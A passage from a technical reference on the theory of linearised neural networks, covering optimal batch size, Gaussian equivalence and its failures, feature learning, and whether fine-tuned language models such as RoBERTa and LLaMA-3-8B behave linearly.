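When all features have equal variance, training on one example at a time works best, provided the learning rate is optimized for each batch size. With 1,000 features and 3,000 noiseless examples, the formula predicts that 5.0% of the initial error remains after training on single examples, 5.7% with batches of 100, and 12.5% with batches of 1,000. Batches of 1,000 give accurate gradients but allow only three updates.

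If the step size is fixed in advance, the best batch size depends on it. With ten features of equal variance, single examples are again best at γ = 0.05. At γ = 0.5, a single-example update triples the expected error, and the best batch size is nine. Single examples with a well-chosen step still reduce the error most, leaving 42% of it per ten examples, compared with 48% for single examples at γ = 0.05 and 52% for batches of nine at γ = 0.5.

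Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same pattern for power-law features, with single examples working best at small step sizes and somewhat larger batches at large ones. For the random features on MNIST, an intermediate batch size gave the lowest error when training used 100 examples in total. A calculation that ignored the coupling between directions, through which errors in one add noise to the others, predicted the wrong batch size.

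They conclude that the best batch is usually small, though their budget ignores the time that parallel processing can save.

### Why images can behave like Gaussian data

A theory that uses only the covariance of the data can predict how a student learns from real images. This is surprising because photographs are not Gaussian. Samples from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance look like blurred clouds, with no edges or objects.

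The explanation is the same as for the local fields of non-Gaussian inputs. The student's error on an image is a weighted sum over thousands of features. If many features contribute and they depend on one another only weakly, this sum is nearly Gaussian, and only the means and covariances of the features matter.

Researchers call this principle Gaussian universality or Gaussian equivalence. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, state it for students trained to convergence on a finite set. Replacing the features and the signal behind the labels with jointly Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit of large size. Mathematicians have proved this for random features when the numbers of inputs, features and examples grow in proportion, and for some tangent-kernel models.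 For real images the evidence is numerical, and Bordelon and Pehlevan also support this point with experiments rather than a proof.

Wen and colleagues also show where the principle fails. They let the numbers of features and examples grow as the square of the number of inputs, which gives the student enough data to learn quadratic functions. In their simulations, students with 50 inputs learned from 1,250 examples, labeled either by a polynomial of a single direction in the input space or by a random polynomial of all directions. The Gaussian theory makes the same prediction for both sets of labels.

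For the random polynomial, the prediction was correct in every case. For the single direction, it was correct only if both training and testing used the squared error. It failed when the student trained with the hinge loss, a common loss for classifiers, or when the test counted misclassified inputs.

A simplified version of the example explains the failure. Let G be the input's component along the teacher's direction, and suppose the label is (G² − 1)/√2. As the student learns, its output starts to include a multiple of the label. The label has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, so replacing it with one in both places leaves the average squared error unchanged. But the label is negative for 68% of inputs, while a Gaussian is negative for only 50%, so the replacement changes the number of sign errors.

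They fix this by leaving the few directions on which the labels depend unchanged and replacing only the rest with Gaussian variables. They prove that this gives the correct errors for a large class of labels and losses. In their example, the original principle remains correct for the squared error used throughout this reference. It still requires the features to depend on one another only weakly, and the inputs of varying contrast violate this condition.

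### Features that never change

The main objection to linearised networks is that they do not learn features. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that with a frozen kernel, "nothing happening inside the network during training affects the evolution". Yet useful internal features are a large part of what people hope to explain about deep learning.

A student with fixed features can need far more examples than one that adapts its features. Suppose the teacher is a quadratic function of one direction among 1,000 inputs. A student with fixed features needs about 500,000 of them, one for each square and each product of two inputs. If these features have equal variance, the linear theory implies that the student needs roughly 500,000 examples to reduce its error by a factor of e. The teacher's direction consists of only 1,000 numbers, and a network that adapts its features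 can concentrate on that direction, as the quadratic students of the previous section eventually do. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes how, more generally, the kernel of a feature-learning network moves towards the target function, which can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs if the initial kernel suits the task poorly. It adds that practical networks often operate far from the fixed-kernel limit.

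Defenders of the linear theory accept this and use the theory as a baseline. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare solvable cases such as kernel regression to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which matches few real systems exactly but builds intuition for many. Kramp and colleagues likewise call the dynamics of linear regression a starting point for studying real networks.

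*Position* (2026) describes a way to measure how far a network departs from the linear theory, by training it alongside its linearised copy and comparing their predictions. If the theory is relevant, the predictions should agree early in training, agree better in wider networks, and diverge as the features change. According to the paper, Lee and colleagues ran this comparison in 2019 on convolutional and residual networks, using CIFAR images.

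The usual name for this regime, "lazy", is disputed. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that earlier work considered only single hidden neurons, whose changes vanish as the width grows. The hidden layer as a whole changes during training, even in the limit of infinite width. But the network still doesn't learn features in the stronger sense, because the kernel remains fixed.

### How far trained networks depart from the linear theory

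Networks trained from random weights generally leave the linear regime. Transformers, the networks behind language models, rely on attention, which combines information from different positions in the input. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) analyses a simplified form of attention and finds that it would need a width of more than 10²⁴ to converge to a fixed kernel on MNIST.

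A nonlinear network can depart from the linear theory for only part of training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training images over 800 epochs, or passes through the data. The kernel changed sharply during the first 50 epochs and hardly at all after about 200. A linear theory built on the initial kernel would not have captured the early change, but one built on the later kernel might describe the rest of training.

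There are signs that too much linearity can hurt language-model pretraining. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of adjusting transformers as they get deeper. One scheme divides each block's contribution by √L, where L is the number of layers, so each block becomes linear in its own weights as L grows. Dividing by L instead keeps the blocks nonlinear. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, the nonlinear scheme needed 11.8% less computation than a standard method at the best shape, and 34.4% less in models with 179 layers. The √L scheme did worse than the standard method in both cases.

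These savings don't isolate the effect of laziness, because the nonlinear scheme also lets engineers reuse a shallow model's best learning rate in a deep one. Dey and colleagues attribute the scheme's growing advantage in deep models to this reuse. They measured the approach to linearity only in a toy network.

Fine-tuning should stay closer to the linear theory, because a pretrained model already has useful features and needs only small changes. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, measured an average weight drift below 0.011 in every group of parameters while fine-tuning the language model LLaMA-3-8B. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99. A change in size alone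 would have the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the linear theory would still apply.

However, cosine similarity can stay high even when a kernel's weak directions change. Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 100 and ten eigenvalues of 1. If the ten small eigenvalues double, the new kernel's similarity to the original is still 0.9995, but the student learns those ten directions twice as fast. This matters for language models because Kowsher and Chen find that a few directions dominate the kernels they measured. According to the linear theory, the weak directions determine the late part of the learning curve.

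In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned model directly with its linearised version. They trained RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small corrections to them. A penalty pulled the trained parameters back towards their starting values. The tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2).

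The table gives some of their results. The output gap is the distance between the two models' outputs, and the KL divergence measures how much their predicted probabilities differ, with zero meaning no difference.

| Task | Strength of the pull | Distance moved by the parameters | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
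| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a moderate pull brings fine-tuning closer to the linear model with little loss of accuracy. The figures support this, but the remaining gap is larger than the paper's title suggests. On SST-2, a pull of 10 reduced the distance the parameters moved by 87%, but it reduced the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and linear models by only 20%, to 0.43. By comparison, the divergence between a prediction made with 96% confidence and an even split is about 0.53. A weak pull widened the gap on this task, although the parameters moved less. Small weight changes, like those in LLaMA-3-8B, are therefore not enough to show that a model behaves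 linearly.

The initial kernel can still be informative when the linear model is inexact. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues calculated it from only 32 training examples per task and took the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, after adding a small constant to both. In the linear theory, a large ratio means that some directions are learned much more slowly than others. When they fine-tuned the first and last layers on four tasks, this ratio ranked the tasks in the same order as their loss on new data after training. The ratio was a poor guide to which layers to fine-tune for a given task.
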